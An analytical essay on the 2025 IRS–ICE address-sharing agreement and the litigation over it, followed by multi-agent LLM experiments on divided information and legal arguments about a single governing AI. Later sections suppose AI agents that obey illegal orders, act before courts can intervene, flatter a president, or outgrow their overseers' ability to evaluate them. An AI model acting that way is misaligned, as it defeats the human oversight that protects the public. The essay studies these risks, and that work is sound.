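On March 20, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to open their records to one another. Eighteen days later the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, agreed to give some taxpayers' addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the bureau of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that arrests and deports people. Three groups of plaintiffs sued, and the court evidence shows in unusual detail what happened when the IRS opened its files to ICE.

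### What the order requires

Executive Order 14243 is called "Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos". In *Data Silos, Dossiers, and Surveillance*, Cody Venzke (2025) summarises the order for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which opposes it. Agencies must give officials chosen by the President or an agency head "full and prompt access" to all their unclassified records and computer systems. They must also allow records to be shared and consolidated within and between agencies. The Department of Labor must open its unemployment records. Agencies must also seek "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money, such as Medicaid, which provides health insurance to people with low incomes, and SNAP, which helps them buy food. The order applies only as far as existing law allows.

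The administration mainly argues that agencies cannot detect fraud and overpayments if they cannot see each other's records. Earlier that month, the GAO had reported that agencies estimated their improper payments at about $162 billion in fiscal year 2024. This was the latest official figure when Trump signed the order. It includes underpayments and payments with too little paperwork to check, so it does not measure fraud.

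Sharing data can help with some of this. If someone claims food aid in two states, neither state can tell from its own records. The federal government already runs a matching programme to find such duplicates, but state SNAP directors told the GAO that the data were often too old or too vague to match. As another example of how hard matching is, Venzke cites a tool that transferred IRS data to student aid applications and in 2024 gave the wrong income information for about 15 per cent of them. Access to a database is also less useful without the people who know its quirks. Venzke's example is the staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, who thought they had found 120-year-olds collecting Social Security benefits because they did not know how the agency's old software handled missing dates.

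The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, agrees that silos are a real problem. But in *Pitfalls of Trump’s Info Silo Executive Order Compromise Privacy*, POGO objects that agencies had only 30 days to withdraw or change guidance that blocked sharing, and that no public list shows which officials have access. Six months after the order, POGO wrote, the administration had not shown that it had stopped any waste or fraud. Six months is a short time to measure savings, so the lack of published results is only weak evidence of what the order can achieve.

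### Why Congress had separated the records

Many divisions between agencies arose by accident, but Congress deliberately restricted the sharing of personal records. According to Venzke, President Nixon used tax and personnel records to attack political opponents. After the Watergate scandal forced Nixon to resign in 1974, Congress passed two laws to stop officials from taking information people gave for one purpose and using it for another.

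The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars an agency from disclosing a person's records, even to another agency, but it has broad exceptions. Employees may see records they need for their duties, and an agency may share records for a published "routine use" that is compatible with the reason it collected them.

Section 6103 of the tax code, which Congress rewrote in 1976, is stricter. It makes tax returns confidential and lists in detail who may see what. People must report their income to the IRS whether or not they trust the government, and they may be less honest if other agencies can read what they report. This applies especially to immigrants without legal status, many of whom file returns. In 2017 the IRS said publicly that it had no authority to share tax data with ICE.

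Section 6103 does allow some sharing for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. Investigators usually need a judge's order to see what a taxpayer has told the IRS. But under section 6103(i)(2), an agency can get certain other information with a written request. For this purpose, the law does not count an address as something the taxpayer supplied. The request must give the taxpayer's name and address, the tax years, the criminal law involved and the specific reason the information may be relevant. Only officials "personally and directly engaged" in the case may receive the information, and they may use it only for that case.

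The IRS had long interpreted this exception narrowly. In *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, Judge Harry Edwards (2026) quotes the agency's staff manual, under which requests for addresses alone were invalid. But he also quotes internal memoranda in which the IRS admitted that the law could be read either way.

### The agreement and the 47,000 addresses

Immigration officials were already seeking taxpayers' addresses before Trump signed the order. In February 2025 The New York Times reported that they wanted 700,000 addresses. On April 7 the IRS and ICE signed a memorandum covering people under criminal investigation for staying in the country after a final order to leave. It closely followed the wording of section 6103(i)(2). ICE would supply the required details for each person and identify the officers working on the case. The IRS would check each request and return any that were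 incomplete.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent signed the agreement for the IRS, which is part of his department. Within days, Melanie Krause, the acting IRS commissioner, decided to resign. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026) attributes the departure of multiple IRS officials to the agreement. According to POGO, IRS lawyers had advised the Treasury and DHS that the agreement probably broke privacy law.

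That summer ICE sent the IRS a file listing about 1.28 million people and asked for their last known addresses. The government's lawyers later acknowledged that sharing on this scale was unprecedented, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal* (2026). The IRS ran the file through an automated matching procedure instead of reviewing each request. On August 7 it gave ICE 47,289 addresses, covering less than 4 per cent of the people on the list.

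The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that, for most of the matches, the IRS disclosed the address it had if a name and identification number in ICE's file matched an IRS record. It did not compare that address with the one ICE had supplied. ICE's address field only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number that could pass for a zip code. All the results went to one ICE employee. Mundo Now's *Federal Appeals Court Blocks IRS Data Sharing With ICE* (2026) adds that ICE had named the same contact for every person on the list.

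On February 11, 2026, the IRS admitted that it had made some of these disclosures by mistake. Some of the addresses in ICE's file had no street name or number, and others read "Unknown Address". The IRS estimated that this affected fewer than 5 per cent of the people whose addresses it had disclosed, or at most about 2,400.

Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who was hearing one of the cases, counted far more violations than the IRS did, about 42,000 according to *IRS Broke Law 42K Times By Giving Info To ICE, Judge Says* (Farrell, 2026). The IRS counted people for whom ICE had supplied a visibly defective address. The judge's total is close to the 42,695 people whom the IRS had matched by identification number without checking whether ICE had supplied an address at all.

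### Two rulings that seem to conflict

The table lists the main rulings. The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court in Washington.

| Date | Court | What the plaintiffs challenged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12, 2025 | District court, Washington | The memorandum | The court refused to block it |
| November 21, 2025 | District court, Washington (Judge Kollar-Kotelly) | The matching procedure | The IRS had to stop sharing unless it complied strictly with section 6103 |
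| February 5, 2026 | District court, Massachusetts | The matching procedure | ICE and DHS could not use the addresses they had received |
| February 24, 2026 | D.C. Circuit | The memorandum | The court upheld the refusal of May 2025 |
| September 8, 2026 | D.C. Circuit | The matching procedure | The court upheld the order of November 2025 |

In February the D.C. Circuit considered only whether the written agreement broke the law. The plaintiffs, a group of immigrant organisations, argued that the IRS could send an address along with other information but not by itself. A 1982 congressional report gave them some support, but the court held that the text of the law was clear and contained no such limit. The plaintiffs also thought it absurd that an agency should need an address to ask for one. Edwards answered that an agency might have an old address and need the current one.

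The court knew about the IRS's admission, which had come out less than two weeks earlier, but the plaintiffs had challenged the agreement rather than how the agencies carried it out. Edwards wrote that the court expected the IRS to follow the address requirement in future.

The September case was about what the IRS had actually done. The court found that the matching procedure probably broke the law, because it did not require ICE to supply any address and did not limit the results to officials working on each case. The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (2026) quotes Judge Cornelia Pillard's view that the failure to require an address was the worst violation. The government had argued that an official could be "personally and directly engaged" in an investigation that began with a broad look at the data. But Bloomberg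 Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court* reports that the government's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the exchange, as carried out, did not comply with section 6103.

The two rulings are therefore compatible. ICE may get the address of someone it is investigating for a crime if it makes a proper request, but it may not get addresses by sending the IRS a list of 1.28 million people without the required details. Both rulings were about temporary orders, so neither settles its case.

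The government has also appealed the Massachusetts order. At a hearing on October 7, 2026, judges of the First Circuit, the regional appeals court, repeatedly suggested that the government's argument could let it target almost anyone's tax returns (Manganis, 2026, *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*). As of December 2026, that hearing is the latest reported step in the litigation.

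### What the resignations, the law and the courts each did

The resignations did not stop the exchange. Hoover stayed in office when he opposed the Huston Plan, and the White House needed his agents. Krause had less power because her superior had already signed the agreement and the IRS could run the matching procedure without her. Her departure may have drawn attention to the agreement, but it also removed an objector from the agency.

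The IRS's traditional interpretation of the law gave little protection either. It lasted only as long as the agency's leaders supported it, and once they changed their minds, the D.C. Circuit gave it little weight.

Congress had made the IRS's consent necessary by requiring other agencies to send it a proper request. In this case the IRS consented automatically. The memorandum required it to refuse incomplete requests, and as a separate agency it had the power to do so, but its leaders answered to the same President as ICE's and had little reason to use that power.

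The courts stopped the sharing, but they acted late. Judge Kollar-Kotelly's order came three and a half months after the IRS had sent the addresses to ICE. ICE was not a defendant in her case, so she could only require the IRS to ask ICE to restrict access to them. The Massachusetts court barred ICE from using the addresses almost six months after the IRS had sent them. The courts also could not act until somebody sued. The plaintiffs in Judge Kollar-Kotelly's case included a taxpayers' group and a union of federal employees.

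Members of Congress achieved less. Eight senators wrote to the agencies in February 2026, and Democrats on the House committee responsible for taxes asked for an investigation. When that committee questioned the IRS's chief executive in March, he mostly declined to comment because of the litigation.

Congress can restrict how officials use information within a single agency, and the "wall" inside the FBI was a barrier of this kind, so neither the law nor the courts strictly depended on there being two agencies. But separation made the violation easier to prove and to stop. ICE had to send a file to the IRS, which left a record of what ICE requested and received. The judge could then forbid the IRS to answer any further request that did not meet the law's conditions. If both agencies had used one database, ICE staff could have searched it without asking anyone. The database could have recorded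 every search, but a court would have had to trust the people who ran it to keep and produce that record.

State governments were better placed to resist than the IRS because the President does not appoint their officials. In July 2025 the Department of Agriculture asked the states for data on people who received food aid, including their immigration status. Twenty-one states sued, and a federal judge blocked the department from trying to collect the data from them. In a similar dispute, another judge temporarily stopped the federal health department from sharing Medicaid data from 20 states with DHS. POGO, which describes both cases, also reports that DOGE copied Social Security information on more than 300 million Americans to a separate cloud server without needing anyone outside the agency to agree, and that the public learned of it from a whistleblower.

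### Sharing under clear rules

Governments need to share some information, as the failures before September 11 showed, and most critics of the order accept this. Venzke recommends a plan that a federal commission produced during Trump's first term. The commission proposed a service that would link records for one project at a time and keep each project's data separate, and it rejected a single store of federal data. Other safeguards would include removing names, deleting the data when the project ended and publishing a list of approved projects. The National Science Foundation is already running a pilot.

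This would preserve most of the benefit for research, since someone studying whether a training programme raises wages does not need to know who the trainees are. It is less suited to finding fraud, because an agency that wants to stop a payment has to know whose payment it is. But an agency can often find this out without getting another agency's whole file. To find pensions still being paid to people who have died, the paying agency could send its list to the agency that records deaths and get back only the names that match. Neither would need a permanent copy of the other's records, so a thief or a disloyal employee could steal less.

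Small exchanges like these would not satisfy everyone in the administration. Venzke cites an official who wanted a central store of data for an "AI-first strategy" and saw privacy laws as a "roadblock". The official was at the General Services Administration, which handles property and purchasing for other agencies.

Clear rules also have to be enforced. Section 6103 and the memorandum both set out what a request must contain, yet the IRS disclosed tens of thousands of addresses without checking. Judge Kollar-Kotelly therefore required the IRS to notify her and the plaintiffs of any new requests from DHS. The government complained that this was "highly unusual and harmful". The D.C. Circuit called the complaint "weak sauce", according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026), because the IRS could file the notices under seal to keep investigations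 secret. The judges thought advance notice was a reasonable compromise, since an unlawful disclosure would be difficult or impossible to undo.

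## Experiments on groups of AI agents with divided information

When real agencies fail to share information, it is hard to tell how much of the failure comes from the division of information itself. Before September 11, for example, secrecy rules and overwork also kept the CIA and the FBI from sharing facts. Researchers have run a cleaner test by dividing the facts of a problem among several AI agents, which have no budgets or territory to defend. Each agent, a large language model of the kind behind chatbots, reads its share of the facts, exchanges messages with the others and chooses an answer. The researchers compare the group with a single agent that has all the facts.

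### The hidden profile

Several of these tests use a design that the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985 to study human groups. Each member gets some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The shared facts favour a wrong option, but the unique facts together favour the right one. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, summarise a 2012 review of the human experiments, which found that groups talked much more about shared facts than about unique ones. Groups with a hidden profile were also significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact.

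*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) adapted the design for AI agents. In one of its tasks, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate after heavy rain. They can cross a bridge to West City, drive through a tunnel to East Town, or go up to North Hill by a driveway or on foot. All four know that West City has well-stocked hotels, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, that the school on North Hill lacks privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails. North Hill looks like the worst choice on these facts, but each leader also knows one more.

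| Leader | Fact that only this leader knows |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck |

Leader 1's fact might seem reassuring, because the bridge is still above water. Combined with leader 2's fact, it means the bridge is about to flood. Leaders 3 and 4 together can work out that the fire has probably cut off the tunnel. That leaves the driveway to North Hill. No leader can reach this answer alone, and nobody tells them that the others have different information.

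Li and colleagues first tried three such tasks on 96 people, in groups of four who chatted online for 15 minutes. Before the discussion, 12.5 per cent of the participants' choices were correct. Discussion raised this to 38.5 per cent, compared with 60.4 per cent for people who had all the facts from the start. Agents running GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, went from 0.8 to 23.3 per cent on the same tasks, compared with 73.3 per cent with all the facts. The model was better than people at solving the problem when it had all the facts, but worse at pooling what a group knew.

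### HiddenBench and the facts nobody mentioned

The full set of tests, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks. Li and colleagues wrote three, adapted five from earlier human studies and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80 per cent of the time when given all the facts, and at most 20 per cent of the time when given only their own share of them.

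The experiments covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Agents in groups with divided facts were right 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in groups, at 67.1 per cent, but that was 31 percentage points below its score with all the facts. Models that were better at solving the tasks alone were not reliably better in groups.

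These figures do not measure how often divided information would mislead a real organisation, because the shared facts in every task favour the wrong answer. In ordinary work they often favour the right one, and then a group that ignores its members' private facts will still do well.

To find out why the groups failed, Li and colleagues made every agent reveal all its facts at the start of the discussion. On a sample of 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent. The agents could therefore reason well enough once they had the facts. Adding an agent to summarise the discussion helped much less, because a summary cannot include facts that no agent has mentioned.

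Li and colleagues conclude that agents do not think about what others might know but have not mentioned. Agents in the better groups noticed new information ("Your point about the dam is new to me") and asked for more, while those in the weaker groups agreed on East Town before the important facts came out. The forced disclosure is better evidence that agents fail to share than that they fail to ask, because it makes asking unnecessary. But telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised their score on three tasks only to 46.7 per cent, from between 20 and 24 per cent when the instructions merely encouraged cooperation.

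Agents did better with a simple procedure. For two rounds, each had to share one or two relevant facts and give one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the best evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. GPT-4.1's score on the 18 tasks rose from 3.7 to 80.0 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3 to 72.7 per cent. These gains closed about 86 and 68 per cent, respectively, of the gap between ordinary discussion and forced disclosure. However, each agent in the evacuation task has only eight facts to choose from, and an agency with millions of files could follow the same procedure without mentioning the most important one.

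Another remedy, telling one of the four agents to argue against the others, had mixed results. It raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3 to 49.2 per cent but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent. This test used few tasks, and scores depended heavily on which tasks were in the sample. Without a dissenter, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55 per cent on the full set but 17.3 per cent on the sample of 18 tasks.

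### A chair for the discussion

Babu and colleagues ran HiddenBench on twelve models, including newer ones such as DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a Chinese model from 2026. When agents running DeepSeek-v4-Pro took turns to speak, with the facts divided among them, their groups still solved only 43.1 per cent of the tasks, compared with 95.4 per cent when every agent had all the facts.

Babu and colleagues then added a controller to run the discussion. After each message, it measures how uncertain the agents are, how much they disagree and whether the message added anything new. It then prompts an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or provide new evidence, or calls on an agent that has said little. Groups of DeepSeek-v4-Pro agents solved every task when the controller followed fixed rules. Groups with this rule-based controller averaged 83 per cent across the twelve models, compared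 with 26 per cent for groups that took turns and about 70 per cent for agents that had all the facts but did not discuss them.

The comparison with full information is not quite fair, because the controlled groups used much more computation. To choose or check its next step, the system tests each possible request on the agents. The controller does not supply evidence or answer the question, so it resembles the chair of a committee more than the head of a merged agency. The result therefore supports Freeman and Rossi's preference for coordinating separate agencies over merging them. However, the agents all answered when the controller called on them, which real agencies do not always do.

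### Sharing facts and sharing conclusions

Agencies often send each other their conclusions without the evidence. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) shows when this loses information. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If each type is equally likely, both agents will correctly estimate a 50 per cent chance of a match, whatever they have seen. They learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, but can find out whether the connectors match by telling each other the types.

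In a harder version with several product features, combining the agents' estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the underlying facts gave it in all 60. Estimates were enough in another task, where three sensors gave independent readings of the same machine, because no reading changed the meaning of another. Much of what agencies know is more like the connectors, where one fact can change the meaning of another. At Washington Mutual, the OTS offered to share the results of its own review of risky loans, but the FDIC wanted the loan files.

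Chu and Shen also tested whether a group does better when one agent asks for what it needs before the other sends anything. One agent had a table of up to 64 entries, and another knew which entry mattered. With short messages, the group answered 74 of 100 cases correctly when the agent with the table had to send what it could without knowing the question, and all 100 when the other agent asked first. Asking first gave no advantage when the agents could compress the whole table into one message. These were small models working on artificial problems, but the result suggests that an agency that cannot send everything needs to know what the other is looking for.

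### Silo-Bench and the cost of coordination

In HiddenBench, agents have only a few facts to combine. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split a larger computation, such as sorting a list of numbers, among agents and required every agent to produce the complete answer. Its 1,620 experiments covered 30 tasks, six group sizes from 2 to 100 agents, three ways of communicating and three models.

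They measured the share of a single agent's performance that a group loses:

Relative coordination cost = 1 − (group's success rate ÷ single agent's success rate)

On the easiest tasks, for example, a single agent with all the data succeeded 96.7 per cent of the time and a pair of agents 82.0 per cent, a relative drop of about 15 per cent (1 − 82.0 ÷ 96.7). The table gives the results for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model.

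| Type of task | One agent compared with 2 | Cost with 2 agents | One agent compared with 50 | Cost with 50 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine separate results, such as finding the largest number | 96.7% and 82.0% | 15% | 33.3% and 18.0% | 46% |
| Pass results along a line, such as running totals | 90.0% and 62.0% | 31% | 30.0% and 6.0% | 80% |
| Reorganise all the data, such as sorting | 80.0% and 41.0% | 49% | 26.7% and 0% | 100% |

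The amount of data grew with the number of agents, so a single agent given all the data for 50 agents also did badly. Near-total failure on the harder tasks therefore reflects both the size of the problem and the division of information. The results for two agents are better evidence of how much division alone hurts performance, because a single agent could usually solve those problems.

Liu and colleagues found that agents often worked out a sensible pattern of communication. When they had to find the largest number, most sent their results to one agent. On the hardest tasks, this made the results worse because the collecting agent received more data than it could handle. Other agents answered too early. One agent in a group of 100 answered after contacting only 28 others. In more than a quarter of the runs whose logs the researchers examined, agents received all the data they needed but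 still miscalculated.

This differs from Li and colleagues' finding that agents reasoned well once the facts were available. The tasks probably explain the difference, since combining eleven facts about an evacuation is much easier than sorting a list divided among 50 agents. A rule that makes agencies share information will help most when the missing information is small and decisive, like the visa that the CIA knew about, and less when someone has to make sense of a great deal of data.

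### Where several agents do better

Dividing work among agents can also help when the information doesn't have to be divided. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group on six sets of tasks. The agents had the same tools, and the single agent got extra steps so that it could use as much computation as a group.

| Task | Change in success rate compared with one agent |
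|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 57% to 81% better |
| Searching the web | From 35% worse to 9% better |
| Office tasks | From 11% worse to 6% better |
| Using a computer's command line | From 19% worse to 2% better |
| Fixing software | 2% to 15% worse |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 39% to 70% worse |

In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation, another a company's filings and a third its operations, while a coordinator combined their work. This raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three steps. A group had separate agents research the recipe and check the materials, and used up its computation on messages.

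Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of the tasks. If this holds for newer models, groups will lose their advantage on more tasks as single agents improve. But their statistical model explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in results it had not been fitted to, so the threshold is a rough guide.

Group size also affects how much computation each agent uses. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when agents built web applications, computation per agent was lowest in groups of about eight and higher in larger groups. This result does not measure the quality of the applications.

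### The single agent's head start

HiddenBench and Silo-Bench give the single agent all the information it needs. A real general delegate would first have to collect the information, keep it up to date and work out which parts matter. It could also have the information and fail to use it, as Britain's FSA did with Northern Rock. In one of Chu and Shen's tests, an agent given a complete table of 1,024 entries found the right one in only 22 of 25 cases, until the researchers gave it more room to reason.

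The models tested are also older than the leading ones of late 2026. HiddenBench and the tests by Kim and colleagues include no models newer than GPT-5 and others from 2025, and Silo-Bench includes only three models, all with freely available weights. Newer models may share facts better without being told to, and a single one may handle more data. DeepSeek-v4-Pro's results suggest that the difficulty lasted into 2026, but they do not show how the latest models would perform.

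### Groups in which every agent means well

All the agents in these experiments are supposed to find the right answer, so an agent that withholds a fact can only do harm. In government, withholding can also be useful. Hoover helped stop the Huston Plan by refusing to cooperate, but a similar refusal would count as a failure on a test like HiddenBench.

*Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a check by giving one agent false evidence. In medical and disaster-response tasks, the group had to answer a question, identify the unreliable agent and produce an accurate record of the facts. Averaged over seven models, groups answered 64.7 per cent of the questions correctly but identified the unreliable agent only 14.3 per cent of the time. Groups often got the answer right because the question did not depend on the false facts, which then stayed in the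 record. When Wan and colleagues asked for a full treatment plan in 100 such medical cases, 43 of the plans conflicted with those based on the correct record.

The order in which agents saw information also mattered. When the shared record contained errors, groups did better if agents discussed their own evidence before reading the record. Reading a reliable record early helped little. This gives some support to Camacho and Glicksman's suggestion that agencies pool information but analyse it separately.

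Even here, the agent with false evidence is mistaken rather than malicious, and no agent can veto a decision. In most of the experiments, the agents are also copies of one model, so their errors are probably correlated. To measure the value of a check, researchers could give the agent in charge both harmful and useful plans and let the other agents refuse to help. They could then score the refusals the same way they would score refusals by real agencies, and compare the group with a single agent.

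## One AI delegate in every office: what is gained and what check is lost

A government that handed all its expert work to one AI system would probably run many copies of it, with at least one in every office. The copies at the tax agency and the border would have the same training and leader, and they could read each other's files. All the copies together would form a general delegate, even though they worked in hundreds of places.

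### What a single delegate could do better

Separate agencies often fail because a fact does not reach the office that needs it, as with the CIA cable that the FBI's *Cole* investigators could not read. Copies of one model could compare each new report with every file the government held, so nobody would have to guess which other office might want the report. In the experiments on divided information, single agents with all the facts generally did better than groups that had to pool them.

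A single delegate would also have less reason to compete for control, because copies of one model would not need separate budgets or careers. Officials could still recreate the old rivalries by giving the copies competing goals. Decisions could be faster, since a single authority would not have needed two others to agree to rescue Northern Rock.

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more general argument for a single decision-maker. He defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a democracy, a dictatorship or a dominant AI. Bostrom argues that a good singleton would solve coordination problems that may be unsolvable while many independent agencies share the top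 level. In an arms race, for example, every country might prefer that all of them stop, but none wants to stop alone and no higher authority can enforce an agreement.

The argument applies less strongly to agencies within one government, because they already have superiors who can settle their disputes. The Justice Department did this for the FBI and the ATF in 2010, although it took years. Bostrom does not assume that a singleton would be good. The power that lets it enforce agreements also lets it defeat any internal challenge, so people who discovered they had trusted a bad one would have no other agency to turn to.

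In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that developers build many AI services, each with a bounded task and limited resources, instead of one agent with broad goals. One service might design a bridge and another look for flaws in the design, while people decided which results to use. A government could then have expert help in every field without any single system holding all the knowledge and authority.

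Drexler's proposal keeps the advantages of division but also some of its problems. Somebody would have to pass information between the services, and there would be a regulatory gap wherever a risk fell outside every service's task. Bounded services would not necessarily restrain a leader more than a single obedient system would, if the same official gave orders to all of them and none could refuse.

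### How one model could reach every office

*The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2025) published in Lawfare, describes how a president might use AI to control the whole executive branch. Rozenshtein argues that the main limit on presidents has been practical. Even a president with the legal right to direct every official cannot know what nearly three million employees are doing, and they often do not know what he wants. The administrators whom Bernstein and Rodríguez interviewed had said much the same.

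The president's staff would first train a model to predict his preferences, using his speeches, policy statements, executive orders and social media posts, and would keep adding new ones. Rozenshtein calls the model "TrumpGPT".

Agencies would then build the model into their daily work. It would check every memo, agenda and recommendation against the president's predicted wishes. Officials might have to clear each decision with it before acting.

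The model would also give answers on matters the president had never thought about. Rozenshtein estimates that even the most engaged presidents can follow only 20 or 30 major issues. The model could compare a rule on wetlands permits with the president's energy policy, or guidance on organic labels with his agricultural priorities.

To keep the model accurate, White House staff would periodically show the president a sample of its decisions and use his reactions to correct it.

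Sampling would reveal a common error but could easily miss a rare one. Suppose that one decision in 1,000 is seriously wrong and the president reviews 20 a week. The chance that a given week's sample contains even one of the bad decisions is about 2 per cent. After 1,000 reviews, roughly a year's work, there would still be a 37 per cent chance that he had seen none. (These figures are invented.)

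The president's reactions would also make the model more faithful to him, but not necessarily more accurate or lawful. A president convinced that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for centrifuges might have marked the Energy Department's correct answer as a mistake.

Rozenshtein expects AI to strengthen presidents in other ways too, including by removing the check that limited staff places on enforcement. Agencies have never had enough people to pursue every violation, and Congress set some harsh penalties assuming that officials would ignore minor cases. An AI system that pursued every violation would make the law more severe than Congress intended.

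He expects AI to make government service faster and less biased, and does not oppose its use. But he worries that the friction of a large bureaucracy, including its expert dissent, may help protect the public from tyranny.

### Objections to the presidential oracle

Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who studies presidential power, questioned whether the scheme would work. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a recorded conversation with Rozenshtein, he gave the example of an American attack on a boat in September 2025. Trump later said he would not have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein guessed Trump would have ordered it if he had expected no bad publicity. A model trained on everything Trump had said might have predicted either answer, because his preferences were unstable or did not yet exist.

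Rozenshtein replied that the model could be imperfect as long as it came closer to the president's wishes than the officials who now interpret them. He thought it would matter least in prominent cases like the boat, where the president's advisers are already paying attention, and most in the huge number of routine rulings on benefits, taxes and immigration. An administration could score every asylum application with one model and make approval easier or harder from the centre. This reply is strong because the model can apply one strict standard everywhere without a subtle understanding of the president.

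Goldsmith also pointed out that agencies learn from one another when they deliberate, and may bring up facts the president did not know. A model trained on the president's past statements cannot supply facts those statements never contained, such as the Energy Department's knowledge of centrifuges. Rozenshtein answered that it remains to be seen whether AI systems can replace such deliberation.

Goldsmith suggested that a sensible president might prefer several oracles, each trained on the judgement of an expert he trusted. Both men thought this would increase the president's control. It would preserve some specialist knowledge, but the president would choose the specialists, so they would be less likely to oppose him than officials with their own legal duties.

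Goldsmith was very sceptical that the government could build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein agreed about the complete version, but argued that even a 10 per cent increase in a president's power would be a major change. His forecast has little evidence behind it so far. In the lecture he mentioned that DOGE had used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an email, but he told Goldsmith that he knew of this only from public reports and was unsure how far it had gone.

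### Information sent up, and refusals lost below

In a Lawfare reply, *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) sees the greater danger in the Oval Office. He argues that a president would gain more from sending information up to one model than from sending his opinions down through many copies. He imagines a system that draws on classified and public data and advises the president directly. He thinks presidents will come under pressure to use one as company executives and presidents' own subordinates come to rely on AI.

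DiNapoli would divide this system into several agents, perhaps one for each Cabinet department or one each for briefings, legal analysis and criticism. If the agents kept their data separate, a falsehood that one invented might never reach the others. Investigators could also tell more easily which agent had done what. His design deliberately restores silos to contain mistakes. It offers no protection against the president, because the agents would only advise him and none could withhold consent.

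He worries that a sycophantic system could become an echo chamber, and that a president might defer to it completely. As a partial safeguard, Congress could fund the system only if it logged the president's questions and its answers. The logs would preserve evidence like the file ICE sent to the IRS, but only people with the authority to read them would see it.

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026), a second Lawfare article, describes several protections that a government could lose by replacing officials with obedient AI agents. Rozenshtein wrote it with two other legal scholars, so it develops his earlier argument more than it tests it.

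Officials can refuse an illegal order. The law gives them some protection for refusing, and a later administration may prosecute those who carry the order out. Officials can also tell the press or Congress, as they did about the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. An AI system built to keep government secrets would not disclose wrongdoing this way by default. AI agents might also finish an action before a court could stop it, or act online without revealing that they worked for the government.

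The data exchange between the IRS and ICE suggests that the most serious of these losses could be the time courts have to intervene. Human officials ran that exchange, and a judge still did not stop it until months after the IRS had sent the addresses. Refusal may protect people less than O'Keefe and colleagues imply, since the acting IRS commissioner's resignation did not stop the exchange. Their point about obedience also depends on how the AI system is designed. Developers already train many models to refuse some requests, but a government that runs its own copy of an openly available model can retrain it to comply.

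### Safeguards that depend on the same overseers

Separate safeguards are most useful when one still works after another has failed. If a central bank explains its reasoning poorly, legislators can still question its governor, check whether inflation is on target and appoint someone else. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that safeguards could lose this independence from one another if an AI system with governing authority became far more capable than the people overseeing it.

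Transparency, questioning and penalties work as safeguards only if overseers can evaluate the system independently. They must be able to understand its reasoning, judge its answers and tell when it has done something wrong. If they lose that ability, all three safeguards fail together. Three safeguards that each miss one abuse in ten will together miss only one in a thousand if their failures are unrelated, but one in ten if they always miss the same abuses.

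Rost also describes one governing AI as a single point of failure, because an error in its goals would affect everything it controlled. He suggests that several systems with different goals, each able to check the others, might fix this. He is less confident that better institutions could enable citizens to understand and contest the decisions that govern them.

This theoretical argument concerns systems much more capable than people, and Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the question, does not claim to show when they will exist. But the capacity to oversee can decline for simpler reasons. Britain's FSA had too few people supervising Northern Rock, so both the supervision and the internal checks on it were weak. A government that dismissed its experts because an AI system could do their work would weaken its inspectors, its courts' witnesses and its own agencies at once.

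### The arithmetic of consent

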